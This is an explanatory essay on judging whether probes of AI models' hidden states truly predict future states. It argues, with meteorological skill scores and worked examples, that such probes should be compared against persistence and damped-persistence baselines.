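# Do a model's internals predict an agent's future? Testing probes against the forecast that nothing changes

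## What is claimed when a probe "predicts the future"

Researchers often study what a neural network represents by training a second, much smaller model, called a probe, on the network's internal activity. If the probe can recover some fact from the activity, such as the position of a piece on a game board, then the activity contains information about that fact. In the last few years, researchers have also trained probes to predict future facts, such as the words a language model is about to write or whether a coding agent's program will pass its tests twenty steps later. They often report success, but these results are harder to interpret than they look. Most things stay the same from one moment to the next, so a probe that detects the present state will also do well at predicting the future one.

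A door in a simulated house stays as it is, open or shut, from one moment to the next 95% of the time. A probe that recovers only whether the door is open now will therefore be right about the next moment roughly 95% of the time. Its advantage over guessing also fades slowly. If open and shut doors are equally likely to change, and the door's past makes no difference, the chance that the door is in its present position ten moments later is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or 67% (the 0.9 is 1 minus twice the 5% chance of a change). Someone who compares 67% with the 50% expected from a coin toss could mistake the difference for foresight ten moments ahead.

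### Hidden states, probes and horizons

An AI agent acts in an environment over many steps, as when a coding agent reads files, edits them and runs tests. Its run through one task is called a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, one per step. A state is whatever the researchers want to predict about the agent or its surroundings, such as whether a door is open, where a robot's arm is, or whether a program passes its tests. At each step, the agent's network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations, typically a few thousand numbers. The vector at one layer at one moment is called a hidden state. These terms are standard but confusing, since a hidden state belongs to the network and a state usually belongs to the world.

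To test whether a probe predicts the future, researchers run the agent on many tasks and store its hidden states. At each step t they also record a label, such as 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is shut. They then train the probe to predict the label at step t+k from the hidden state at step t, without changing the network. The number k is called the horizon, or lead time in forecasting, and each horizon gets its own probe. For yes-or-no labels the probe is usually a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and converts it into a probability. Finally, the researchers score the probe on tasks they did not use to fit it.

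A probe can use any pattern in the hidden state that correlates with the later label. If the hidden state contains the door's present position, and that correlates with its later position, the probe can predict the later position from the present one, whether or not the network represents anything about the future.

### How researchers score a probe

The most common score for yes-or-no labels is AUROC, often shortened to AUC. It is the probability that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three test cases where the door is open k steps later, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two where it is shut. The open case scores higher in five of the six possible open-shut pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a rare label does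 not inflate it the way it inflates the percentage of correct answers. Persistence still inflates it, however. If half the doors are open, the door probe that detects only the present state gets an AUROC of 0.95 for the next moment.

R squared scores forecasts of quantities such as heights and distances. It is 1 minus a ratio: the sum of the forecast's squared errors divided by the sum one would get by always guessing the average. Suppose a robot's gripper will be at heights of 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm in four test cases. Always guessing the average, 25 cm, gives squared errors that add up to 500. If the forecast is just the gripper's present height, which is 12, 19, 32 and 39 cm in those cases, the squared errors add up to 10, and R squared is 1 − 10/500 = 0.98. The average is a weak baseline for anything that moves slowly. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and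 colleagues (2025) probed OpenVLA, a network that controls a robot arm. They wrote that an R squared above zero for the next state would be trivial because the next state so resembles the present one, and they had their probes predict the change instead.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for three events, of which the first two happened, give (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09)/3, or 0.047. A forecaster can score about as well without looking at anything, by always answering "5%" for an event that happens 5% of the time, which gives 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports a real case. On one benchmark, the agents' programs parsed more than 92% of the time, and the probe for this label had a low Brier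 score even though its AUROC was below 0.60.

### From tokens to states

Language models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In an early version of the question, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) asked whether a single hidden state already contains tokens beyond the next one. It studied GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the next token is "New", and the question is whether the hidden state at "in" also contains "York".

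Their simplest methods were linear models that predicted the later token from the hidden state, either directly or by first predicting the later hidden state. The better of the two correctly predicted the token after next in 29.2% of 1,000 test cases. The researchers got better results by copying the hidden state into a run of the same model on an unrelated prompt, which they had optimised for this purpose, and reading the model's prediction there. This method's accuracy for the token after next was 48.4%, more than twice that of a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs.

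The 48.4% was measured only where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which probably favours easy text. In the transplant runs the model also received the tokens in between, so it had already seen "New" when it had to predict "York". This likely explains why the transplant's accuracy barely fell with distance (46.9% two tokens further on), while the linear model, which had only the hidden state, dropped to 15.8%. Later results on text are also modest. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) examined models as they wrote out their reasoning step by step. The true token was among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time for the next two steps, and the paper concluded that foresight was limited overall.

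Meanwhile, other researchers had moved from predicting future tokens to predicting future states. Silva and colleagues list some of this work. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found future moves in the hidden states of a chess-playing network, and Jin and Rinard recovered the future execution states of small grid-world programs from a language model. Probes for coding agents, robots, video models and stories followed.

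The move from tokens to states makes "no change" a stronger forecast. A token is rarely the same as the one before it, so "no change" is a poor forecast for text, and a comparison with chance or with token pairs is reasonably fair. A state, however, can stay the same for many steps. In the coding-agent data of Silva and colleagues, the median run had 52 steps and the median number of edits was two, and a program's test results can change only when the agent edits it. Video is similar. *Video-Mirai* (2026) trained a small decoder to reconstruct a future frame from a video model's hidden state on the current segment. With an ordinary model, the reconstruction stayed close to the current frame, as one would expect if the hidden state contained only the present. In video with little motion, such a reconstruction would still match the future frame quite well.

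### Decodability, anticipation and use

People who report that a network's hidden states predict the future may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is decodability, which means that a probe can recover the future state better than chance. To show this, researchers only need to fit a probe, test it on unseen tasks and find an AUROC reliably above 0.5. Careful researchers also shuffle the labels at random and refit the probe as a control. When Silva and colleagues did this, their AUROC fell to 0.50. The control rules out the possibility that a flexible probe found patterns in noise. It can't rule out persistence, and the door probe would pass it, because shuffling removes the hidden state's relationship to the present label as well as to the future one.

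Anticipation is a stronger claim, that the hidden state contains information about the future beyond what the present state, the history and the task provide. To support it, the probe has to beat a rival forecast on the same test cases, and that forecast must be given the present state, the history, or whatever else an observer could have known.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes both comparisons. Four open language models each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another model divided the stories into events and labelled whether each event changed something within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. Probes on the hidden states at the end of an event predicted the labels of later events. They were scored by average precision, which is a ranking score like AUROC but has a chance level equal to the label's frequency.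 For the next event, the probes beat a forecast based only on those frequencies by 0.19 to 0.28, depending on the model, and they kept some advantage for at least four events ahead. The paper also tests two predictors trained on numerical summaries of the story text up to exactly the same point. The probes beat the better of these by only 0.04 to 0.09 for the next event, and they did not reliably beat both for later events.

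So the same probes predict four or more events ahead by one standard and only one event ahead by the other. Both results are correct, but only the comparison with the text bears on anticipation, and its result depends on which text predictor is used. Jung and colleagues point out that a stronger text predictor might do better. In three of their four models, a summary of only the recent text predicted the next event better than both main text predictors, though still not as well as the hidden states. Even a very simple baseline can account for a probe's apparent success. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) studies language-model agents in the simulated households of ALFWorld. The quantity of interest fell steeply with the number of actions since the agent had made a plan, so a predictor could appear useful just by tracking that number. The researchers therefore compared their probe with a baseline that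 used only the step count, and the probe did better on tasks it had not seen.

The third claim is that the agent uses a representation of the future when it acts. A probe's score can't establish this, even if the probe beats a strong rival forecast, because the agent's later layers may ignore what the probe finds. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, had three language models navigate small grids with obstacles, and trained probes to rank the possible moves by how far each would leave the model from the goal. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe picked out the best move while the model preferred a worse one. To show that the agent uses a representation, researchers have to alter it and check whether the behaviour changes to match. In the story experiments, the behaviour changed to match in one model but not in another, although the next events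 were about as easy to decode from both.

### Accuracy and skill

Early weather forecasters met the same difficulty. In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that 96.6% of his 2,803 forecasts were correct. G. K. Gilbert soon pointed out that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

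Finley's forecasts were clearly informative. In Murphy's table, a tornado followed 28% of the forecasts of a tornado and fewer than 1% of the others. The percentage of correct forecasts hid this because most of the cases, some 2,700, were quiet ones that anyone could have got right. Similarly, a probe may score worse overall than the forecast of "no change" and still contain some information about the rare moments when things do change.

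Gilbert proposed subtracting the successes that a random forecaster would have had, and attributed the remainder to "skill in inference". Meteorologists still use the word "skill". *Forecast verification*, a reference website they maintain, defines accuracy as the agreement between forecast and observation, and skill as accuracy relative to some reference forecast. Skill takes into account that a forecast may be accurate simply because the weather is easy to forecast, as when it predicts clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

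Others in the same debate raised points close to the problem of the door. H. H. Clayton observed in 1891 that the percentage of successful forecasts is higher when the weather is settled than when it changes often, so the figure reflects the weather as well as the forecaster. H. A. Hazen argued a year later that the most successful forecaster, over time, would be whoever "foresees the changes best". Gilbert compared forecasts with random chance. According to *Forecast verification*, chance is usually not the best reference, at least in meteorology, and the long-run average or persistence may be better. Measuring a probe against an AUROC of 0.5 or against a probe with shuffled labels also compares it with chance.

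## Skill scores and the choice of a reference forecast

A skill score puts the comparison between a forecast and a reference forecast into one number. It is the improvement over the reference, divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

A perfect forecast has a skill score of 1, one that equals the reference has 0, and a worse one has a negative score. Against the forecast of "no tornado" every time, Finley's skill was (96.6 − 98.2)/(100 − 98.2), or −0.89. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* credits the definition to a 1985 publication by Murphy and Daan.

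If the score is an error, a perfect forecast scores 0 and the formula becomes simpler:

skill = 1 − error / reference error

A skill score is the share of the reference's error that the forecast removes. Error here will usually mean the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes. Some forecasters use its square root instead, which gives a different score. If a forecast halves the reference's root-mean-square error, its skill is 0.5 by that measure but 0.75 by the MSE, because the squared error has fallen to a quarter. *Skill Scores*, a EUMeTrain training page for meteorologists, specifies that both forecasts be tested on the same cases. Otherwise a probe could look skilful only because its cases were easier.

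### Scores that already contain a reference

R squared is a skill score of this kind, with the average as its reference. *Common Verification Methods*, a chapter of a manual for weather forecasters, calls it the reduction of variance. It has no lower bound, and a negative value means that the average would have been the better forecast. The earlier gripper forecast has an R squared of 0.98 but a skill of exactly 0 against persistence, because it is itself the persistence forecast.

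R squared normally uses the average of the test cases as its reference forecast, but nobody knows that average until all the outcomes are in. *Common Verification Methods* prefers the long-run average because a forecaster could have used it. For a probe, the equivalent is the average over the training runs. Using that average makes the reference slightly easier to beat, because no constant forecast has a smaller squared error on the test cases than their own average.

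Papers sometimes report the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes under the name R squared, and this can be much more flattering. If the gripper's heights are 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm and the forecasts are all 10 cm too high, the correlation is perfect, but the skill against the average is only 1 − 400/500, or 0.2. Murphy worked out the general relationship in 1988:

skill against the average = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − (b/s_o)²

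Here r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, s_f and s_o are their standard deviations, and b is the average error. The second term penalises forecasts that vary too much or too little given their correlation with the outcomes. ICTP's lecture slides *Verification of climate forecasts* note that past data make it easy to correct an average error and sometimes possible to correct the amount of variation, but raising the correlation is much harder.

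For labels with a few categories, a recent probing study uses a measure with the same form. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained small recurrent networks to control hidden automata. An automaton is a machine with a handful of states, in which each incoming symbol moves it to a next state. One of them, for example, tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent sees the symbols but never the state. It chooses about half the symbols itself, while the rest are random, and it gets a reward only if the automaton ends in an accepted state. A linear probe then tries to read the automaton's present state from the network, and Allchin scores it by what the paper calls recovery:

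recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

"Majority" is the accuracy of always naming the most frequent state. Recovery is therefore skill against the majority class, with 1 as the perfect score. It is more informative than the raw gap in accuracy, since a gap of 20 percentage points is a recovery of 0.4 if the majority class makes up 50% of the cases and 0.8 if it makes up 75%. Allchin counted a state as not recovered if the average recovery over five training runs was below 0.5. By that standard, the probe failed on 86 of 103 automata in which no symbol merges two states, which means the agent has to keep track of the whole history. The choice of 0.5 did not matter much, since with any threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 the probe failed on between 75% and 87% of these automata.

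The agent's own behaviour affects this reference. If an agent learns to keep the automaton in one or two states, the majority class grows and the probe has less left to recover. Allchin therefore also ran the trained networks on random symbols, which raised the share of failures from 83% to 90%. In a preliminary experiment with language models, recovery on the harder counting tasks fell from 0.48–0.62 at a "horizon" of 8 to 0.13–0.25 at 24, where "horizon" means the length of the run, not how far ahead the probe predicts.

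Allchin's probes read the present state, for which the majority class is a reasonable reference, but it would be a poor reference for a future state. The door from the earlier example stays as it is 95% of the time. Suppose a probe predicts with 96% accuracy whether it will be open at the next moment. Measured against the majority class, which is right 50% of the time, the probe's recovery is (0.96 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.92. Measured against persistence, its skill is (0.96 − 0.95)/(1 − 0.95), or 0.2.

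### The errors of three simple forecasts

The base-rate forecast is always the long-run average, or the long-run frequency if the label is yes or no. The persistence forecast is the present value. Damped persistence moves the present value toward the average, and moves it further when the correlation between present and future is weaker. Climate forecasters have used damped persistence for sea temperatures outside the tropics, assuming that last month's departure from the average shrinks to about 37% of its size over three months.

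To compare the three, suppose that a quantity is stationary, meaning that its average and spread stay the same over time and the correlation between its values at two moments depends only on the number of steps between them. This correlation is the autocorrelation, written ρ(k) for a gap of k steps, or ρ for short. To simplify the algebra, we shift and scale the quantity so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let x be its value now and y its value k steps later. Then x² and y² both average 1, and xy averages ρ.

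- The base-rate forecast is always 0, so its MSE is the average of y², which is 1.
- Persistence forecasts x. Its MSE is the average of (y − x)² = y² − 2xy + x², which is 1 − 2ρ + 1 = 2(1 − ρ).
- Damped persistence forecasts ax for some constant a. Its MSE is 1 − 2aρ + a², which is lowest at a = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ².

| ρ | MSE of base rate | MSE of persistence | MSE of damped persistence | Skill of damped persistence over persistence |
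|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 0.40 |

Persistence beats the base rate only if 2(1 − ρ) is less than 1, so ρ must exceed 0.5. Below that, the present value still contains some information about the future, but persistence weights it too heavily. Murphy's 1988 formula gives the size of the penalty. Persistence forecasts vary exactly as much as the outcomes, so their skill against the average is ρ² − (1 − ρ)², or 2ρ − 1. Damping removes the (1 − ρ)² term, which leaves a skill of ρ².

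As ρ approaches 0, the MSE of persistence approaches 2, twice that of the base rate. Its root-mean-square error is then √2 times as large, or about 41% above that of the base rate. The European weather centre's guide for forecasters gives the same figure relative to the climatological average (ECMWF, 2015). Even a sophisticated weather model has the same error as persistence at long range, if its forecasts vary as much as the real weather but no longer correlate with it.

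The last column of the table is a problem for probing studies. Damped persistence uses only the present value and a constant estimated from past data, so it involves no foresight. Yet its skill over plain persistence is 1 − (1 − ρ²)/(2(1 − ρ)) = (1 − ρ)/2, which is 40% at ρ = 0.2.

A probe learns to damp its forecast even if nobody designs it to. Suppose the only useful information in a hidden state is the present value. A linear probe trained to minimise squared error on the future value will then give the present value a weight of about ρ. It will beat plain persistence on new test cases, and by a larger margin the further ahead it predicts, since ρ usually falls with distance. Researchers who compared it only with plain persistence might well mistake this for evidence that the network predicts future values.

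### Yes-or-no labels

The same algebra works for a label such as "the door is open", with the Brier score as the error. Suppose the label follows a two-state Markov chain, so its chance of changing depends only on its present state. At each step, a shut door opens with probability p and an open door shuts with probability q. In the long run, the door is open a fraction π = p/(p + q) of the time, and the label's autocorrelation at lag k is ρ(k) = (1 − p − q)^k.

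The base-rate forecast always gives the probability π, and its Brier score is π(1 − π), the variance of the label. Persistence gives a probability of 1 if the door is open now and 0 if it is shut, so its squared error is 1 when the door has changed and 0 otherwise. A door is open now and shut k steps later with probability π(1 − π)(1 − ρ), and the reverse is equally likely, so persistence has a Brier score of 2π(1 − π)(1 − ρ). Damped persistence gives the probability π + ρ(1 − π) if the door is open now and π − ρπ if it is shut. These are the true probabilities given the present state, and their Brier score is π(1 − π)(1 − ρ²). All three scores are the earlier errors multiplied by π(1 − π), so persistence still beats the base rate only when ρ is above 0.5, and damped persistence still has a skill of (1 − ρ)/2 relative to persistence.

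The door from before has a 5% chance of changing state at each moment, whether it is open or closed, so ρ(k) = 0.9^k. Ten moments ahead, ρ is 0.35 and persistence is correct 67% of the time. But its Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting the base rate of 50%, because it gives every forecast with certainty and a third of them are wrong. Persistence has the better Brier score up to six moments ahead, and the base rate does from the seventh on. At ten moments, damped persistence forecasts a 67% or 33% chance that the door will be open, depending on its current state, and scores 0.22.

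When a label is rarer, accuracy, and therefore recovery, can fail to reflect useful information in a forecast. For example, suppose a warning light is on 10% of the time, coming on with a probability of 1% per step and going off with a probability of 9%, which again makes ρ(k) = 0.9^k. The chance that the light is on ten steps later is 41% if it is on now and 6.5% if it is off. Both are below one half, so the yes-or-no forecast is always "off", with an accuracy of 90% and a recovery of exactly 0. The Brier score is still better for damped persistence (0.079) than for the base rate (0.090), which gives a skill of 0.12.

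Real labels rarely follow such a simple chain, but researchers don't need the chain to compute damped persistence. They can take all the training steps at which the door was open and count how often it was open k steps later, then do the same for the steps at which it was shut. These two frequencies are the forecast. For a quantity, the equivalent is a regression of the later value on the present one, fitted on the training runs with an intercept. (Either forecast can also start from a probe's estimate of the present state instead of the true one, which usually makes a weaker reference.)

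### The most accurate simple forecast

Forecasters could choose whichever reference makes them look best. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, says it is generally agreed that the reference should be the most accurate of the simple methods. More than thirty years earlier, meteorologists had worked out when persistence beats the long-run average and shown that a weighted combination of the two beats both. Murphy was surprised that these results had had "relatively little if any impact" on how forecasters measured skill, and warned that using the combination as the reference would lower many published scores.

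For a stationary quantity, the best combination of persistence and the average gives persistence a weight of ρ and the average a weight of 1 − ρ. This forecast is called damped persistence. The choice of reference matters most near ρ = 0.5, where the two simpler forecasts are equally good. A probe with an MSE of 0.6 then has a skill of 0.40 against either of them, but only 0.20 against damped persistence. At ρ = 0.9 damping makes little difference, since the reference error is 0.19 with damping and 0.20 without. With a good estimate of ρ, damped persistence is at least as accurate as the other two at every horizon, so a graph can use the same reference throughout.

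In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert evaluates a climate model that forecast the average temperature of the coming European summer each spring from 1983 to 2009. The measure extends the Brier score to whole probability distributions, and lower scores are again better. The model scored 0.138. Always giving the distribution of all 27 summers scored 0.215. A forecast fitted to the previous summer's temperature scored 0.179. It gave that temperature a weight of 0.55, so it was a form of damped persistence. The model's skill is 36% against the long-run distribution and 23% against damped persistence. Siegert suggests using as the reference whatever forecast one would turn to if the real one were unavailable, and says that the average frequency is often a poor choice.

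Hurricane forecasters routinely use such a reference. CLIPER, short for "climatology and persistence", is a statistical model that predicts a storm's path from inputs such as its present motion and from the behaviour of past storms. It uses no information about the surrounding atmosphere. Persistence here means that the storm keeps *moving* as it does now, which is far more accurate than assuming that it stays in place. The US National Hurricane Center treats CLIPER's errors as the level of "no skill". *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) puts the Center's average error 48 hours ahead in the Atlantic in 2025 at 53.4 nautical miles, and CLIPER's at 190.6. The Center's skill is therefore 1 − 53.4/190.6, or 72%.

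Such a reference also helps to separate bad forecasting from difficult weather. In 2025, the Center's 48-hour forecasts of wind speed had an average error of 13.7 knots, 37% higher than in the five years before. But the storms were also harder to predict that year. The equivalent reference model for wind speed did 40% worse than usual, so the skill of the Center's forecasts rose slightly, from 39% to 41%.

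Critics have objected that CLIPER is a poor measure of difficulty and have recommended an average of several weather models as the baseline. Cangialosi and colleagues reply with an unpublished study by the Center covering 1990 to 2009, in which CLIPER's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in the Center's own path errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. They accept that CLIPER is probably less useful for judging a single storm. The reference for a claim of anticipation should contain no foresight, and an average of weather models contains a great deal, so the critics' baseline would also test something different.

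A forecast that beats a weak reference can fail to beat a stronger one. El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, and climate centres had traditionally judged their forecasts of it against persistence alone. Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, built a stronger reference from persistence, recent trends and the long-run average. They chose its inputs to "avoid any pretense of predictive ability" from physics. Its regression equations use at most four inputs each, and most use two or fewer.

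Three years later, *How Much Skill Was There* (Landsea and Knaff, 2000) compared the simple regressions with twelve other models, some of them full simulations of ocean and atmosphere, on the very strong El Niño of 1997–98. Nearly all of the twelve beat plain persistence over the event as a whole, but none beat the regressions at any lead time up to eight months. One simulation, from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, had a root-mean-square error of 1.06 °C when it forecast the end of the event three to five months ahead. Persistence had an error of 2.79 °C and the regressions 0.76 °C. By this measure, the simulation's skill is 0.62 against persistence and −0.39 against the regressions. These figures rest on only two forecasts, but the pattern over the whole event is similar.

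Landsea and Knaff distinguish skilful forecasts from useful ones. National weather centres correctly predicted the effects of this El Niño half a year ahead, because such events tend to last into the northern winter and peak then. A probe could be useful in the same way. If it detects that a coding agent's program is broken, and broken programs tend to stay broken, it may give good early warning of failure even if there is no evidence that the agent's network represents the future.

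### Why AUROC is harder to interpret

Most published probes for yes-or-no labels come with an AUROC, which can't be converted into skill in the same way because it isn't an average of errors on individual cases. AUROC depends only on how the cases are ranked, and plain and damped persistence both rank the doors that are open now above the doors that are shut. They therefore have the same AUROC, which for a two-state Markov chain is (1 + ρ)/2, however rare the label. The base-rate forecast gives every case the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. Ten moments ahead, plain persistence has an AUROC of 0.67 for the door and looks clearly better than the base rate, although its Brier score is clearly worse.

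One can still put AUROC into the general formula. If persistence has an AUROC of 0.95 and a probe has 0.97, the result is 0.02/0.05, or 0.4. This means that the probe puts 40% fewer pairs in the wrong order than persistence does, counting ties as half. The comparison is legitimate, and much better than comparing the probe with 0.5. But it doesn't mean that the probe has removed 40% of the error in any forecast, and the probe's probabilities may be worse than those of the reference.

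As ICTP points out, all of a forecaster's probabilities could be double what they should be without affecting this kind of score. For example, doubling the warning light's probabilities from 41% and 6.5% to 83% and 13% leaves its AUROC at 0.67 but raises its Brier score from 0.079 to 0.100, which is worse than the base rate's 0.090. Someone who only wants to know whether a hidden state contains some information may not care that a probe is overconfident, especially since an adjustment fitted on the training runs could correct it. Anyone who acts on the probabilities should care, and the slides recommend reporting at least one score of overall quality alongside AUROC in that case.

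### Proper scores

The overall score for a probe that outputs probabilities needs to come from a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other forecast gets a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper because, for an event with true probability p and a forecast f, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest at f = p.

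Some natural-looking alternatives fail this test. One is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which has an expected value of p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f for an event with probability p and a forecast f. If the probability is 41%, a forecast of 41% has an expected error of 0.48, while a forecast of 0% has an expected error of only 0.41. Selecting probes by this score would therefore favor those that forecast 0% for any event with a probability below 50%. Skill scores can also lose the property slightly if their base rate comes from the test cases, so it is safer to take it from the training runs.

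The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so lower is better. Both scores are used outside meteorology. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgement Open scores its participants with the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Logistic regression minimises the logarithmic score during training, so that score is also a natural choice for testing such probes.

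With this score, plain persistence is useless as a reference. It gives every change a probability of 0, so its error becomes infinite at the first change, and any probe that never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1 would then have a skill of 1. Damped persistence avoids this problem. With logarithms to base 2, scores are in bits. If the reference gives the true probabilities given the present state, a probe's expected gain over it can't exceed the number of bits of information about the future that the hidden state adds to the present state. For the door at the next moment, the base-rate forecast scores 1 bit and damped persistence scores 0.286. A probe that scored 0.25 would have a skill of 0.75 against the base rate and 0.13 against damped persistence, and only its 0.036-bit gain over damped persistence would count toward anticipation.

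## What the reference forecast is allowed to know

Comparing a probe with persistence favors persistence, which starts from the true present state that the researchers recorded as a label. The probe has only the hidden state, so it must first recover the present state from that, usually with some errors. Those errors can make the probe lose to persistence even if the hidden state contains information about the future.

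Researchers can use the true present as the reference and accept that the test is hard. Or they can train a second probe to estimate the present from the same hidden states, and use that estimate as the forecast for every later step. This reference, called estimated persistence, should make the same mistakes about the present as the probe under test.

### Three probes

Suppose a label is "yes" half the time and has flipped in 10% of cases k steps later. Persistence is then wrong 10% of the time. Consider three probes:

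- Probe A reads the present with 90% accuracy and has no information about flips. It is wrong if it read the present correctly and the label flipped, or if it misread the present and the label stayed the same. Its error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.
- Probe B reads the present perfectly. It also predicts 40% of the flips, but raises a false alarm in 2% of the cases without one. Its error is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 7.8%.
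- Probe C reads the present as badly as A and predicts flips as well as B, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. It is wrong whenever it makes exactly one of them, so its error is 0.1 × 0.922 + 0.9 × 0.078, or 16.24%.

| Probe | Error | Skill against true persistence | Skill against estimated persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | −0.80 | 0 |
| B | 7.8% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| C | 16.24% | −0.62 | 0.10 |

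Probes A and C have almost the same accuracy (82% and 84%), and both do much worse than true persistence. Only the comparison with estimated persistence distinguishes them. Probe C would have to identify the present state with more than 97.4% accuracy for its information about flips to give it positive skill against true persistence.

A probe that beats true persistence is more accurate than an observer who can see the current state and assumes it won't change. This is the relevant comparison for someone who could check the state directly, for instance by running a coding agent's tests. A probe that beats estimated persistence predicts the future better than a forecast that uses a second probe to estimate the current state from the same hidden states and assumes it won't change. This comparison is closer to the question of what the network represents, but it depends on the quality of the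 second probe. If the second probe identified the current state with only 80% accuracy, estimated persistence would be wrong 26% of the time, and probe C's skill would rise from 0.10 to 0.38 without any change in probe C. So the probe for the present should get the same layers, training runs and tuning as the probe for the future.

Hurricane forecasters have a similar choice. Their no-skill model, CLIPER, uses the storm's current position and motion. They can take these from the estimates available when the forecast was made, or from the "best track", a reconstruction produced after the storm. According to Cangialosi and colleagues, the best-track version has substantially lower errors, but the version with real-time inputs is a fairer baseline for real-time forecasts. The National Hurricane Center has had both versions of its baseline for wind speed since 2006.

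### A test on video

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Time-JEPA*. They started from V-JEPA 2.1, a network that learns from video by predicting its own representation of hidden parts of a clip. They trained it further to recover measurements such as a car's speed, the position of a robot's arm and the angle of a person's knee. Then they froze the network, showed it 12.6 seconds of video, and trained probes to predict 46 such variables at eight horizons, from 0.2 to 1.6 seconds after the last frame. Six of the variables describe cars, 26 robots and 14 people. The score was the root-mean-square error, scaled by each variable's spread and averaged over the variables.

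The probe had a higher error than true persistence at 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, but a lower error from 0.6 seconds on. It beat estimated persistence at all eight horizons. Li and colleagues say the two results together suggest that the probe predicts how the physical state will evolve, rather than only estimating the current state.

The comparison with estimated persistence rules out a probe like A, which reads the present and repeats it. But the researchers trained their probe on future values, and such a probe learns to pull its forecasts toward the average, as damped persistence does. They report no comparison with damped persistence. To see whether this matters, suppose the hidden state contains information about the present and nothing else about the future. The probe's best forecast is then its estimate of the present multiplied by the autocorrelation ρ.

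Suppose half the variables are slow, like positions, and the probe reads their present values with an R squared of 0.9. The other half are fast, like velocities, and the probe reads them with an R squared of 0.5. At a short horizon, let ρ be 0.99 for the slow variables and 0.6 for the fast ones, and at a longer horizon 0.97 and 0.3. These values are invented, but the formulas for the errors are those of the previous section, extended to an imperfect reading of the present. If the reading has an R squared of R, estimated persistence has a mean squared error of 1 − 2ρR + R, and the damping probe has one of 1 − ρ²R. Taking square roots and averaging over the two kinds of variable gives:

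| Average error | Short horizon | Longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| True persistence | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Estimated persistence | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Probe that only reads and damps | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Damped persistence from the true present | 0.47 | 0.60 |

This probe reproduces the published pattern without anticipating anything. It is less accurate than true persistence at the short horizon, more accurate at the long one, and more accurate than estimated persistence at both. Its long-horizon advantage over true persistence comes only from the fast variables, for which persistence makes large errors and the probe stays close to the average. For the slow variables, true persistence remains far more accurate. Damped persistence from the true present is more accurate than the probe at both horizons.

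Time-JEPA's variables do differ in this way. In a separate experiment with horizons up to one second, the probe's R squared was 0.86 to 0.92 for the positions of a robot's arms, but 0.18 to 0.36 for the velocities of its hands. An average over all 46 variables could therefore hide that the probe beats persistence for some kinds of variable and loses to it for others.

Training on future labels can teach a probe to extend trends as well as to damp its forecasts. After 12.6 seconds of video, a hidden state may well encode both where things are and how fast they are moving. If a gripper is at 20 cm and rising at 5 cm per second, a probe can forecast 23 cm for 0.6 seconds later by continuing the line. This does predict how the state will evolve, but anyone who had seen the last few positions could do the same, as CLIPER does for storms. The equivalent here is a regression of each future value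 on the last few true values, fitted separately for each horizon. It would account for both damping and trends, and the researchers could fit it to measurements they already have.

Time-JEPA's hidden states may still contain anticipation. The probe might beat such a regression, especially where a car is about to brake or a hand is about to close. But the two published comparisons can't distinguish anticipation from damping and extrapolation.

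### Step count, past states and text

Besides an agent's present state, an observer usually knows how many steps it has taken, what happened at each, and what text it has read and written. The reference forecast can include any of this information, and a probe's skill normally shrinks as more is included.

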